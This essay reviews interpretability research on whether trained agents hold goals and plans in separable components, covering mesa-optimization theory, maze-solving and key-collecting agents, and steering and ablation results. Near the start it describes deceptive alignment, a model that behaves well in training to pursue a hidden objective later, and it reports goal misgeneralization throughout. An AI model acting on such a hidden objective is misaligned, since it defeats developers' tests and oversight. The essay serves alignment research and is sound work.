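# Localized plans and goals in trained agents: do they show that learned search sits in separable components?

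## What it would mean for learned search to have a place in a network

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each with its own adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input, such as a picture of a game board, each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as a move. A training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, over many examples, in whatever direction improves the score. Some trained networks play chess or solve box-pushing puzzles so well that researchers suspect they plan, though nobody programmed them to. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what such networks compute by studying their weights and activations.

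A network that has learned to plan might have parts that a researcher could point to and read, with the goal in one spot and the moves under consideration in another. Researchers have found promising candidates, including a few of the parallel grids of numbers inside a maze-solving agent and one small unit of a chess network. But a plan could sit in a different place from the process that makes it. A network might store its next few moves in one easily found spot but use almost all its other parts to find them.

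### Optimizers that training produces

Much of the interest in this question comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A route planner is an optimizer, and so is a training procedure, which searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that runs a search of its own, they call the training procedure the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). The base objective is the score that training improves, and the developers write it.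 The mesa-objective is the standard that the network's own search applies. Nobody writes this standard, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

The definition concerns what happens inside a system, so good results alone don't make it an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle because of the search its designer did, but the cap itself runs no search.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a maze. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same score, so training can't favor one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. This is more worrying than an agent that gets lost, because the skill carries over to the new maze but the intended objective doesn't. Later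 researchers studied this failure as goal misgeneralization. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues consider, deceptive alignment, a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well throughout training because that serves its objective later. Behavioral tests would then fail to reveal the wrong objective, so finding it would require examining the network's internals.

The essay *searching for searching for search* describes the hope of finding a network's search process, learning from it which goal drives the network, and perhaps swapping in a different goal while keeping the network's abilities intact (retargeting). All of this would be much easier if the search and its goal sat in a compact part with clear boundaries.

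The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer does not imply that search sits in a separable component. Hubinger and colleagues apply the term to the whole network, insofar as it implements an optimization process, and warn against reading it as "subsystem". A network with its search spread across every layer would still count. The definition also requires an explicitly represented objective, which slightly favors localization because something in the network has to encode that objective, though it needn't be compact. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge any given network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that nobody in 2019 had an example of a mesa-optimizer, and that follow-up work turned to whether learned goals could differ from the training signal.

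### Why training might or might not produce search

Tic-tac-toe doesn't need search, because a few simple rules give perfect play. Chess has far too many positions for that, and Hubinger and colleagues sketch a toy model of the difference. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the space of possible policies. Training has P bits to spend across N situations, each of which needs its own policy. A network that can do x bits of searching for itself in each situation costs training f(x) bits to build, and training spreads whatever remains over all N situations. Each situation then receives

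(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Let P be 1,000 and let each bit of built-in search cost 20 bits to build. With 10 situations, a bit of search takes 2 bits of tuning away from each situation and gives 1 back, so training does best to build none. With 1,000 situations the same bit of search takes away 0.02 and still gives 1 back, and training does best to put everything into search. Hubinger and colleagues call their simplifying assumptions questionable, but the direction is plausible: the more varied the task, the more a general search procedure pays.

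Others doubt that search is often advantageous. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes the related argument that search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy, and argues that the programs training finds are much less likely to involve search than people commonly believe. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, describes a practical obstacle for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of steps to produce each output. Its layers also don't share weights, so the network has to learn a routine separately for each time the search uses it. Recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, avoid part of this problem.

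### The parts of a search

An invented game helps to distinguish the ideas. A robot stands on a five-by-five board with some walls and one flag. Each turn, a network moves the robot one square up, down, left or right. The goal is to reach the flag in as few moves as possible.

A programmer who wrote a search for this game would write five separate pieces of code. The first defines the goal, which is to stand on the flag's square. A generator produces candidate routes, and a model of the moves works out where each step leads. For example, "right" moves the robot one column over unless a wall blocks it. An evaluator scores each route against the goal, perhaps by its length, and a selector picks the best. Because the goal is separate from the rest, the programmer only has to change one line if the flag moves.

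*Searching for Search* gives a reason to think a learned search would be separable in the same way. A search procedure that can handle many targets can't have one target built into it, so the target has to enter as an input. Hand-written methods work this way. A*, a standard route-finding method, takes a target coordinate, and Monte Carlo tree search, which chess engines use to explore possible continuations, takes an evaluation function. Even a network with a single final goal might need an adjustable target if it breaks the problem into subgoals.

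The same essay also gives reasons for doubt. A learned search may never list whole routes. It might instead work on constraints, such as the fact that every route to the flag must pass through one gap in the wall. The candidates would then be gaps, and a researcher who looked only for routes would find nothing. *searching for searching for search* lists ten possible substeps, including generating, eliminating, comparing, merging and splitting options. It notes that some are interchangeable, since merging two options amounts to modifying one and eliminating the other. Two accurate descriptions of the same process can therefore differ on which parts it has, which complicates any claim to have located "the evaluator" in a network. The essay reaches a definition broad enough to cover every kind of search, but calls it useless as a guide to finding one. The five parts are a sensible list of things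 to look for, but training doesn't require a network to divide its search that way.

### Search, look-ahead and rules of thumb

The robot could do well without search by using a heuristic such as "if the flag is to the right and no wall is in the way, go right," which depends only on the current board. Look-ahead requires the network to represent a later move, such as a right turn two squares further up, and use that representation to choose "up" now. This may involve only one line of moves. Search involves several candidates, such as the routes above and below the wall, with a score for each and a choice between them.

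Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, make the same distinctions for chess. If a network plays a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) purely because of how the pieces are arranged on the current board, it is using a heuristic. Looking ahead along one line of play is a stronger ability, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines.

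In practice, the line between search and other processes is unclear. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* describes a selection process as one that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries again and eventually outputs a single choice. A thermostat is the usual example of a system that doesn't do this, because it just follows a rule. Yet one could also describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down", so *searching for searching for search* treats the distinction as a continuum.

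Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A robot that drew up one route, detected a wall across it and repaired the route would arguably meet all three conditions while considering only one candidate at a time. Whether its successive repairs count as "several candidates" is partly a judgment call. Planning in this sense falls somewhere between bare look-ahead and full search.

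We can't tell which of these the robot does by watching it play. With the walls fixed, there are at most 600 ways to place the robot and the flag (25 squares times 24), so a table of 600 memorized moves could match a perfect search on every move. Bush and colleagues raise the same difficulty, noting that some other mechanism might produce the behavior of agents that seem to plan.

### Where a network could hold a plan

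A convolutional network, the usual kind for images and grids, computes many channels in each layer. Each channel is a grid of numbers, which in a board game can line up with the board, one number per square. In the robot's network, one channel might be high on the flag's square and another on every wall square. A channel could also hold part of a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues draw an idealized version for a box-pushing game, with one channel that is high on every square from which a box will move down and another that is high on every square from which a box will move right. If the robot is going to move up twice and then right, an "up" channel would be high on its present square and the one above, and a "right" channel would be high on the next square up. A researcher could then read the route from the two channels.

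The network computes each channel by applying the same small set of weights, a kernel, around every square. If the kernel covers three by three squares, information travels at most one square per layer. Information about a flag four columns away therefore needs at least four layers, or four repetitions of one layer, to reach the robot's square. Even a channel that represents the plan clearly may be the result of many steps of computation.

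Transformers move information differently. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues study treats each square of the board the way a language model treats a token, a word or piece of a word. Every square has its own list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. This running total is the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one square's list to another's. For each pair of squares a head computes a weight, which sets how much the receiving square takes from the sending one. In the standard design the weight comes from a score

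hᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K hⱼ

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the residual-stream lists of the receiving and sending squares, and W_Q and W_K are matrices that the head has learned. The robot's board would give each head 25 × 25 = 625 weights, which a researcher can print out and look at. A head that always put a large weight on the pair "robot's square takes from flag's square" would be an obvious suspect for carrying goal information, and it could do so in one layer, however far away the flag stood.

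Channels and heads are convenient units to study because engineers built them into the network, but the learned computation may not divide along the same lines. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that single neurons and heads often serve several unrelated purposes, and that one representation may spread over several heads or layers.

### Four methods, and what each can show

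A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a fact from a network's activations. A linear probe for the robot's next turn would multiply the activations by one list of weights for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest total. If it does well on new boards, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. The probe might also be computing the answer from a copy of the board in the activations, so Bush and colleagues compare their probes with others that are given only the raw input.

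In activation patching, a researcher runs the network once with the flag on the right and once with it on the left, then repeats the first run with one channel's activations copied from the second. If the move changes from right to left, that channel carried a difference that affects the output. Patching doesn't detect information that is the same in both runs, such as the positions of the walls, or show where the network computed the difference.

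Ablation is a cruder method that sets a channel or head to zero, or to some neutral value, to see what the robot can no longer do. A lost ability suggests that the network depended on something there, but doesn't show what. Zeros can also put the rest of the network in a state that never occurred in training, in which case the loss may come from general disruption.

In steering, the researcher writes new values into the network's activations. If the researcher puts a high number on an empty corner in the "flag" channel, the robot may head for that corner. That would show that the channel can be used to control the robot's behavior, but not that the network ordinarily relies on the channel or that any planning happens there.

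### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A claim to have found a plan or a goal inside a network could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest.

1. A probe can decode information about the plan or goal from the network's activations.
2. A few places hold that information, and changing it there changes what the network does.
3. The process that computes the information runs only in those places.
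4. A researcher can read, remove or replace that process while the rest of the network keeps working.

Each of them can be true while the next is false, and three imaginary versions of the robot's network show how.

Suppose a network ignores the flag and always keeps a wall on the robot's right-hand side. Its layers would still pass the picture of the board along, so a probe would find the flag's square. But erasing the flag from the activations would not change the robot's moves, so the goal information is decodable but unused. Because wall-following is so regular, a more flexible probe might also predict where the robot will be five turns from now, even though the network has no plan.

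In another version, forty channels spread over eight layers compute each square's distance from the flag, going around walls. The flag's square gets a 0, its neighbors a 1, the squares beyond those a 2, and so on. One last channel receives the result and marks the square to step on next, and the output depends on that channel alone. Patching it therefore changes the robot's move every time, and steering it sends the robot wherever the researcher chooses. These results look very localized, even though the channel does none of the computation that finds the route. Reading it reveals the robot's next step, but not which other routes were rejected or why.

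Search can run in one small part of a network without that part being a separable component, meaning one that does one job largely by itself. Suppose the distance-measuring runs entirely in four channels, which also hold the network's only record of the walls. Removing those channels to stop the planning would also make the robot walk into walls. Suppose also that the flag was in the top right corner in every training game, so the weights themselves count distance from that corner. No activation would then hold the goal, so a researcher couldn't overwrite one to give the network a new goal.

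For the strongest claim to hold, removing the search component would have to leave a robot that still avoids walls and registers where the flag is, but wanders. Replacing the component with a hand-written route finder would have to restore the robot's play, and entering a different square as the goal would have to send it there by a short route. A researcher might get some of these results without the others, for example by cutting the component out cleanly and putting in a working substitute without having learned to read the numbers inside the original.

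## A maze-solving agent with eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a real network that closely resembles the imaginary robot with a "flag" channel. It steers a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. About halfway through the network, they found eleven channels that track where the cheese is. By overwriting a single number in one of them, they could often send the mouse somewhere else. As far as they knew, they were the first to pinpoint the representation of a goal inside a trained agent, but they did not find the process that works out the route.

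### The mouse and its training

The network came from earlier research on goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in agents that learn from rewards. They trained one agent on a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still made its way skillfully to the end and often skipped the coin. They also built a maze version. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Hubinger proposed the idea in 2019 of a maze in which an agent could learn to seek the target's usual location instead of the target itself.

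The mazes fit on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with walls filling the space around smaller mazes, and the mouse starts at the bottom left. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. It has no memory, so it computes each move from the current image alone. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

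Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each on 100,000 mazes. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2×2 region for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mostly study the fifth network, whose training mazes had cheese only in the top-right 5×5 region.

The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two squares without backtracking. The network never has to choose between two good routes to the cheese, but it still has to tell correct turns from dead ends.

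### Cheese or corner

In training, the mouse learned to reach the cheese almost every time. When the cheese can be anywhere, it sometimes walks to the cheese, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and occasionally ends up in neither place. To look for a pattern, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the 5×5 region and contained a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split.

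They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. Three measurements proved reliable:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

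A larger value for any of the three distances made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. The model correctly predicted whether the mouse would go there in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%, so using the distances removes a bit more than a third of the errors.

The last measurement, straight-line distance, is the most interesting for anyone looking for a planner, because an agent that counted steps would have no reason to respond to how close the cheese looks when a wall is in the way. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness helps activate the pursuit of cheese, but the evidence is fairly thin. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated (0.886), and leaving out the straight-line one lowers the model's performance by only 0.7 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the analysis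 on 13 of the networks, this factor had no weight in three and the opposite sign in a fourth. They say they are more cautious about it than about the number of steps.

The evidence is stronger for the distance between the cheese and the corner. Dropping it lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, and its weight has the same sign in all 13 networks. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the forum post in which the team first described its work, gives two examples. In one maze the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, while in another it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner.

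Mini and colleagues take these results to mean that the network has several goals, which different situations bring out. The regression alone can't rule out a mouse with one goal that often fails to notice the cheese, and so goes to the cheese when it notices it and otherwise to where cheese used to be. But the network must have learned more than "go to the corner". A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues points out that going to the corner didn't earn full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. The maze differs here from Hubinger and colleagues' red doors example, where both goals scored the same.

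### Picking out the channels

The researchers looked for a representation of the cheese in the activations after eight of the network's 15 convolutional layers. These activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive patch moved with it. Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and picked eleven that behaved this way.

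Selecting channels by eye gives other researchers no cutoff to apply, and it would miss any channel that encodes the cheese's location in a form people can't spot. Channels that track the cheese are unsurprising, since channels line up with the picture and a network that has learned to detect cheese would naturally contain maps like channel 55. It matters more whether the rest of the network uses these maps.

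Mini and colleagues tested this with resampling, a form of activation patching. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with their values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the walls of the second maze shouldn't matter. The mouse should act as though the cheese were where it is in the second maze, so its behavior shouldn't change when both mazes have the cheese in the same place.

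Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The 40% didn't need to be close to 100%, because the new location may lie along the same branch as the old one, or so far from the corner that the mouse would ignore real cheese there too. The 11% is harder to dismiss, and Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also weakly affect behavior through something other than the cheese's location.

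Another version of the test gave a less clear result. It measured how far the probabilities of all the actions shifted, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, and added a comparison with eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

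The location of the cheese makes a difference for the eleven channels and almost none for the others, as the researchers predicted. But with the cheese held in place, replacing the eleven disturbed the mouse more than replacing random channels did, and on the simplest version of the hypothesis it shouldn't have disturbed the mouse at all. Mini and colleagues say the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suspect they happened to pick channels with a large influence on behavior generally. They also note that an average over all squares can't distinguish many trivial shifts from a few at crucial junctions.

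### Overwriting one number

Channel 55 normally reaches about 0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one of its 256 numbers to 5.5, roughly nine times as high, and let the network finish running. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the altered number's position. They had tuned 5.5 on a single maze, and it also worked in others.

It also failed fairly often, so they needed a way to score it. Since the mazes have no loops, exactly one shortest path leads from the start to any target square. Suppose it has n steps, and the network gives probability pᵢ to the correct move at step i. The normalized path probability is then

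(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

which is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. Taking the nth root makes long and short paths comparable: a mouse that makes the correct move with probability 0.9 at every step scores 0.9, whether the target is five steps away or fifty. A single bad junction still pulls the score down. Step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63.

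The researchers removed the cheese from the maze and made each open square the target in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Setting the matching position to 1.0 in all eleven channels raised the average to 0.695.

These scores are per-step probabilities, not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk it without a wrong move about 1% of the time, and less than 3% of the time at 0.695. The mouse can also hesitate or turn back from a mistake and still arrive, which the score doesn't capture. But the averages include squares along the mouse's usual route to the corner, where it would tend to go without any edit.

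Edits work much less well for squares far from that route. When Mini and colleagues edited seven of the channels, which they labeled "effective", the score was about 0.9 for squares on the way to the corner and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. Even for the distant squares, editing beat doing nothing. Asked about the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed that an edit would succeed about half the time for the top left and about 14% of the time for the bottom right, but hadn't calculated the rates.

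Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese outside the eleven channels. They are probably right, but some of the shortfall may arise because a lone spike is unlike the pattern that real cheese produces.

Turner and colleagues describe the network's goal representation as redundant and distributed, and other results support this. When Grietzer set all of channel 55 to zero, the mouse's pursuit of cheese weakened only slightly. The eleven channels also don't all have the same effect. They report that editing channel 88 works much like editing channel 55, but that channel 42 has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. To remove the cheese goal, a researcher would have to deal with all eleven channels and any other parts of the representation that the team didn't find.

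### Adding and subtracting the cheese

The team's first successful intervention was cruder and involved every channel in the layer. They placed the mouse on its starting square and ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese. Subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it gave 32,768 differences, which they called the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step of the mouse's walk.

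On the starting square, the subtraction must give exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, it might produce activations that the later layers can't use. Even so, over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went to the top right instead. When the researchers added random numbers of a similar size, the mouse's behavior became incoherent.

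Subtracting the cheese vector changed the mouse's behavior, but adding it had almost no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the mouse pursues cheese, adding it should have strengthened the pursuit. Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the later layers. This would explain the asymmetry, because a network that already detects the cheese perfectly well would gain nothing from a stronger signal. The proposal also predicts that a cheese vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same part of the picture, and the team found that it transferred when the two locations were within about two squares of each other. In many mazes, subtracting the vector led to almost the same behavior as deleting the cheese from the picture. In a few it didn't, so hiding the cheese is only an approximate account.

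Mini and colleagues made a similar vector for the corner. They edited a maze so that a path reached the extreme top-right square, and took the difference between the activations for the edited maze and the original. Adding this top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to, the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector. They guess that the network tracks the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. This doesn't explain why subtraction failed, since a priority should go down as well as up. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, which surprised them because the network hadn't been trained with such additions.

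A commenter on the forum post suggested using the cheese vector to find the layer where planning begins. Subtracting the cheese from the input would erase it from the picture. Subtraction should keep working in later layers as long as the network is still decoding the picture, so the layer where it stops working would be where the mouse starts to plan its moves. The test depends on the network finishing its interpretation of the picture before it begins to plan. Nothing in training requires that order, and a network could work out dead ends in one part of the maze while it was still detecting objects.

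### A motivation or a belief?

If the cheese vector works by hiding the cheese, it changes what the agent perceives rather than its goal. Another commenter made a similar objection about channel 55, which Turner and colleagues had described as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter thought it at least as likely that the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's model of the cheese's location, not its motivation.

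The first reply in the discussion is that "motivation" is only shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to some place, and that this place follows the cheese whenever there is cheese. On this view, a channel that sets the place is part of the motivation. Any motivation consists of mechanical steps that don't look like motivation individually, so channel 55 can be part of one even though it looks like a mere record of the cheese's position. The second reply is that channels that each encode the cheese's location, such as 42 and 88, seem to start computations that favor pursuing it under slightly different conditions. If they only stored the same belief, one would expect the rest of the network to treat them alike.

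According to the rejoinder, motivations must consist of simpler parts, but editing beliefs probably wouldn't give much control over a more capable agent. Fake cheese will lure a mouse to a square, but it's much less clear which false belief would get a clever agent to put the red balls in the blue basket, because its plans would depend on its beliefs in complicated ways. It would be better to edit something closer to the agent's values. The team's side largely concedes this, replying that redirecting the search of a very advanced AI this way isn't practical, and that the work is mainly interesting as a way to learn how training builds motivations.

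The critic seems to have the better case about channel 55. The edits change which place the mouse approaches, but none of them makes it avoid the cheese or treat the place differently once it arrives. The tendency to approach appears to lie in the weights that process the channel afterward, which the edits don't change. This difference matters for proposals to control an AI by replacing its goal, because changing where a target appears to be achieves much less than changing the target itself.

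### Direction channels near the output

These experiments don't show how the network gets from the cheese's location to a move. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of the eleven channels. A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023), started near the output, at the last convolutional layer, which feeds the few layers that produce action probabilities.

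Its author built two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese starts upward in one and to the right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. Across rotated versions of the pair, its activations summed to more than 35 whenever the path led up, and to at most 10.4 otherwise. Channel 73 did the same for "right". Other channels in the layer seemed to represent left, down or some combination of directions, though the author checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes.

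The author then placed the mouse on decision squares in random mazes and picked out the cases where one of these channels had a total above 30. For channel 73, the mouse went right about 98% of the time, both in mazes like those in training and in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In the familiar mazes, the cheese lay to the right in all of those cases. In the unfamiliar mazes, going right led to the cheese in only 33% of the sample and to the corner in 65%. The later layers thus used the channel in the same way in both kinds of maze, but the channel didn't track the cheese in the unfamiliar ones. The author notes that the comparison isn't perfectly fair, because decision squares in the familiar mazes tend to be nearer to both the cheese and the corner.

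An ablation supported this reading. The author generated 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up, and set channel 121 to zero. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, compared with 40% when the network was intact. Zeroing 16 of the most important channels changed much of the mouse's behavior in the original pair of mazes, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author concluded that many channels share the information. Zero was also a poor neutral value for some of these channels, whose activations never come close to zero in normal runs.

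The author hypothesizes that the network contains many components that each push for a particular action, sometimes the one that leads to the cheese and sometimes the one that leads to the corner. The last layers add up the pushes, and the stronger side determines the action. If this is correct, the misgeneralization has already happened by the time the direction channels take on their values, and the last layers only pass it on. The study therefore identifies a place where the error is visible but doesn't explain why the channels come to favor the corner. The author makes what they call a wild guess that the mouse first learned to go to the top right, then gradually learned to go to the cheese, and that training stopped before the older habit had disappeared.

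One commenter thought this was basically what shard theory describes, and the author agreed. According to *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024), shard theory models a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, or "shards", each active in certain contexts. Turner's team had this theory in mind when they began the project. Shard theory fits the mouse better than the idea of a mesa-optimizer with one explicit objective, because the mouse's choice between cheese and corner depends on how far apart things are.

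The cheese's location is easy to read after eight convolutional layers, and the direction to take is easy to read after fifteen. After the eighth layer, each activation still depends on only part of the picture, so none can reflect a complete route across a large maze. The network probably does much of the work of combining the cheese's location with the walls in the next seven layers, but neither study traces how. The direction channels don't contain a route either. Channel 121 has high values only around the mouse's current position, much like the imaginary robot's last channel, which marks only the next square. A network could choose between two destinations by adding up competing pushes, as the follow-up suggests, without generating a route and evaluating it.

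## A key-collecting agent that uses the same channels for every goal

The mouse's maze contained only one object, the cheese, so a few channels could specialize in it. A master's thesis under Jonathan Shock at the University of Cape Town studied a network that has to distinguish between up to three keys and a gem. (The student is probably Ben Sturgeon, whose profile on the funding site Manifund describes a master's degree with Shock on the inner workings of such agents.) The network's later convolutional layers appear to use the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activation, rather than separate channels for each. Even so, the student could often change which target the agent went for by adding a single number throughout a layer.

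### The task and the network

The game, Heist, belongs to the same collection of 16 games as the mouse's maze, and a program generates its levels. The agent has to reach a gem. In the simplest levels, nothing blocks the way. In the hardest, the agent must first collect blue, green and red keys, always in that order, and each key opens a lock.

The student's network has five convolutional layers, and the mouse's has fifteen. Three fully connected layers follow the five, combining information from the whole picture to produce the move. The design follows *Understanding RL Vision*, an analysis of an agent trained to collect a coin. A small network leaves less to analyze, but this one learned the game only with an unlimited supply of new levels. It played almost perfectly after about 800 million training steps.

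When the student removed all the locks, the agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it still went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. It kept to the order from training, much as the mouse kept visiting the corner.

### One channel, four levels

To see how the network distinguishes between targets, the student put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and let it walk to a target once. At each step, the student ran the network on four versions of the picture that differed only in whether the target was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. Any difference in the activations therefore had to come from the target.

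The student averaged each channel over its whole grid. The channels that varied most were active for all four objects, at a different level for each, whereas a channel specific to the blue key should have a high average for that key and low averages for the other three objects. The four averages also rose and fell together as the agent walked. Their mean correlation was 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last two convolutional layers.

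The correlations are weaker evidence for shared channels than they seem, because the four pictures were nearly identical. The averages would probably rise and fall together in most channels, including one that only detected blue keys. The gaps between the four curves are better evidence, but each picture contained only one target, so the gaps could reflect either which object the network is pursuing or simply which object is in the picture.

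### Adding the same number everywhere

If the level of activation distinguishes the targets, changing it might make the agent switch targets. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a different target in each of the four arms and the positions shuffled between trials. In each edit, the student added the same number, or offset, to every activation in a layer.

Without an edit, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a made it take the green key first in 94%. The best offset in this layer for the red key, subtracting 5.8, sent the agent there in only 52% of trials, and no offset sent it to the gem in more than 3%. Edits to earlier layers worked better for both targets. Adding 0.30 in conv2a sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time, and an offset in conv1a, the first layer, sent it to the gem 50% of the time. The agent could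 still navigate, although it more often collected nothing at extreme offsets.

An edit to one of the mouse's cheese channels specified a place, whereas a uniform offset contains no information about place. Because the positions were also shuffled, the network had to find the green key. Adding the offset looks more like changing the agent's goal than any edit in the maze experiments does.

The student's explanation makes the edit look less like a change of goal. Activations in conv4a are strongly negative at the start of a level and rise as the agent collects things, so adding a positive offset makes the network's state resemble a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone and the green one is next. If this is right, the agent is still following its usual order, and the offset has changed only its record of how far it has got. The dispute over whether editing channel 55 alters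 a motivation or a belief applies here too.

The explanation also fits only some of the results. If it is right, larger and larger offsets should lead the agent to the red key and then to the gem. This roughly happened in conv2a, where the red key peaked at +0.30 and the gem reached 12% at +0.40. In conv4a, however, the red key required a negative offset, which should have mimicked an earlier stage. The student is unsure why and suggests that some kind of wraparound may be responsible. The student also had to try many offsets to find the useful ones, because it is hard to know in advance which target an offset will lead to.

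### Marking the places still to visit

The student then found that, in channel 18 of conv4a, the negative numbers follow the maze's corridors and cover the areas the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the values around it jump from strongly negative to near zero. Over one level, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. The student calls this mechanism spatial gating.

A channel's average therefore depends partly on how much of the maze the agent has yet to visit. This helps explain why the average differs between stages of the game, and it means the average doesn't encode only the current target.

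The student describes the negative numbers both as marks on places where the agent still needs to go and as suppression of goals whose turn hasn't come. Setting the activations in a region to zero should make the agent ignore that region if the numbers are marks, but attract the agent to it if they are suppression.

In the cross-shaped maze, the student held the activations at zero in some arms but left the maze itself unchanged, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In every trial, it went to an arm that the student had not zeroed. In one example, zeroing three arms sent it to the green key in the fourth instead of the blue key. This favors the idea that the activations mark where a goal is. The activations also approach zero in normal play, so this test is less artificial than adding 4.8 everywhere.

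Next, the student shuffled the targets among the arms. The agent avoided the zeroed arms whichever targets they held, so the edit acts on places, not particular keys. A researcher can use the edit to send the agent to the green key, but only by knowing where that key is and zeroing the other arms.

To find out how many channels this takes, the student started with all 32 in the layer and removed them from the edit one at a time, as long as the edit kept working. Thirteen were enough to keep the agent out of a zeroed region every time, wherever the targets were. Dropping a single channel from this set could lower the success rate by up to 25%. Other sets might work as well, since the procedure doesn't compare all of them. The thirteen channels are about 40% of the layer, compared with 9% for the mouse's eleven cheese channels in their own layer.

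### Does the network choose its goal before its direction?

The student also trained linear probes on most of the layers, some to identify the current target and others to identify the direction to move.

| Probe accuracy for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

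The student concludes that the convolutional layers identify the goal and that the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) then plan how to reach it. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the agent's goal without ruining its navigation.

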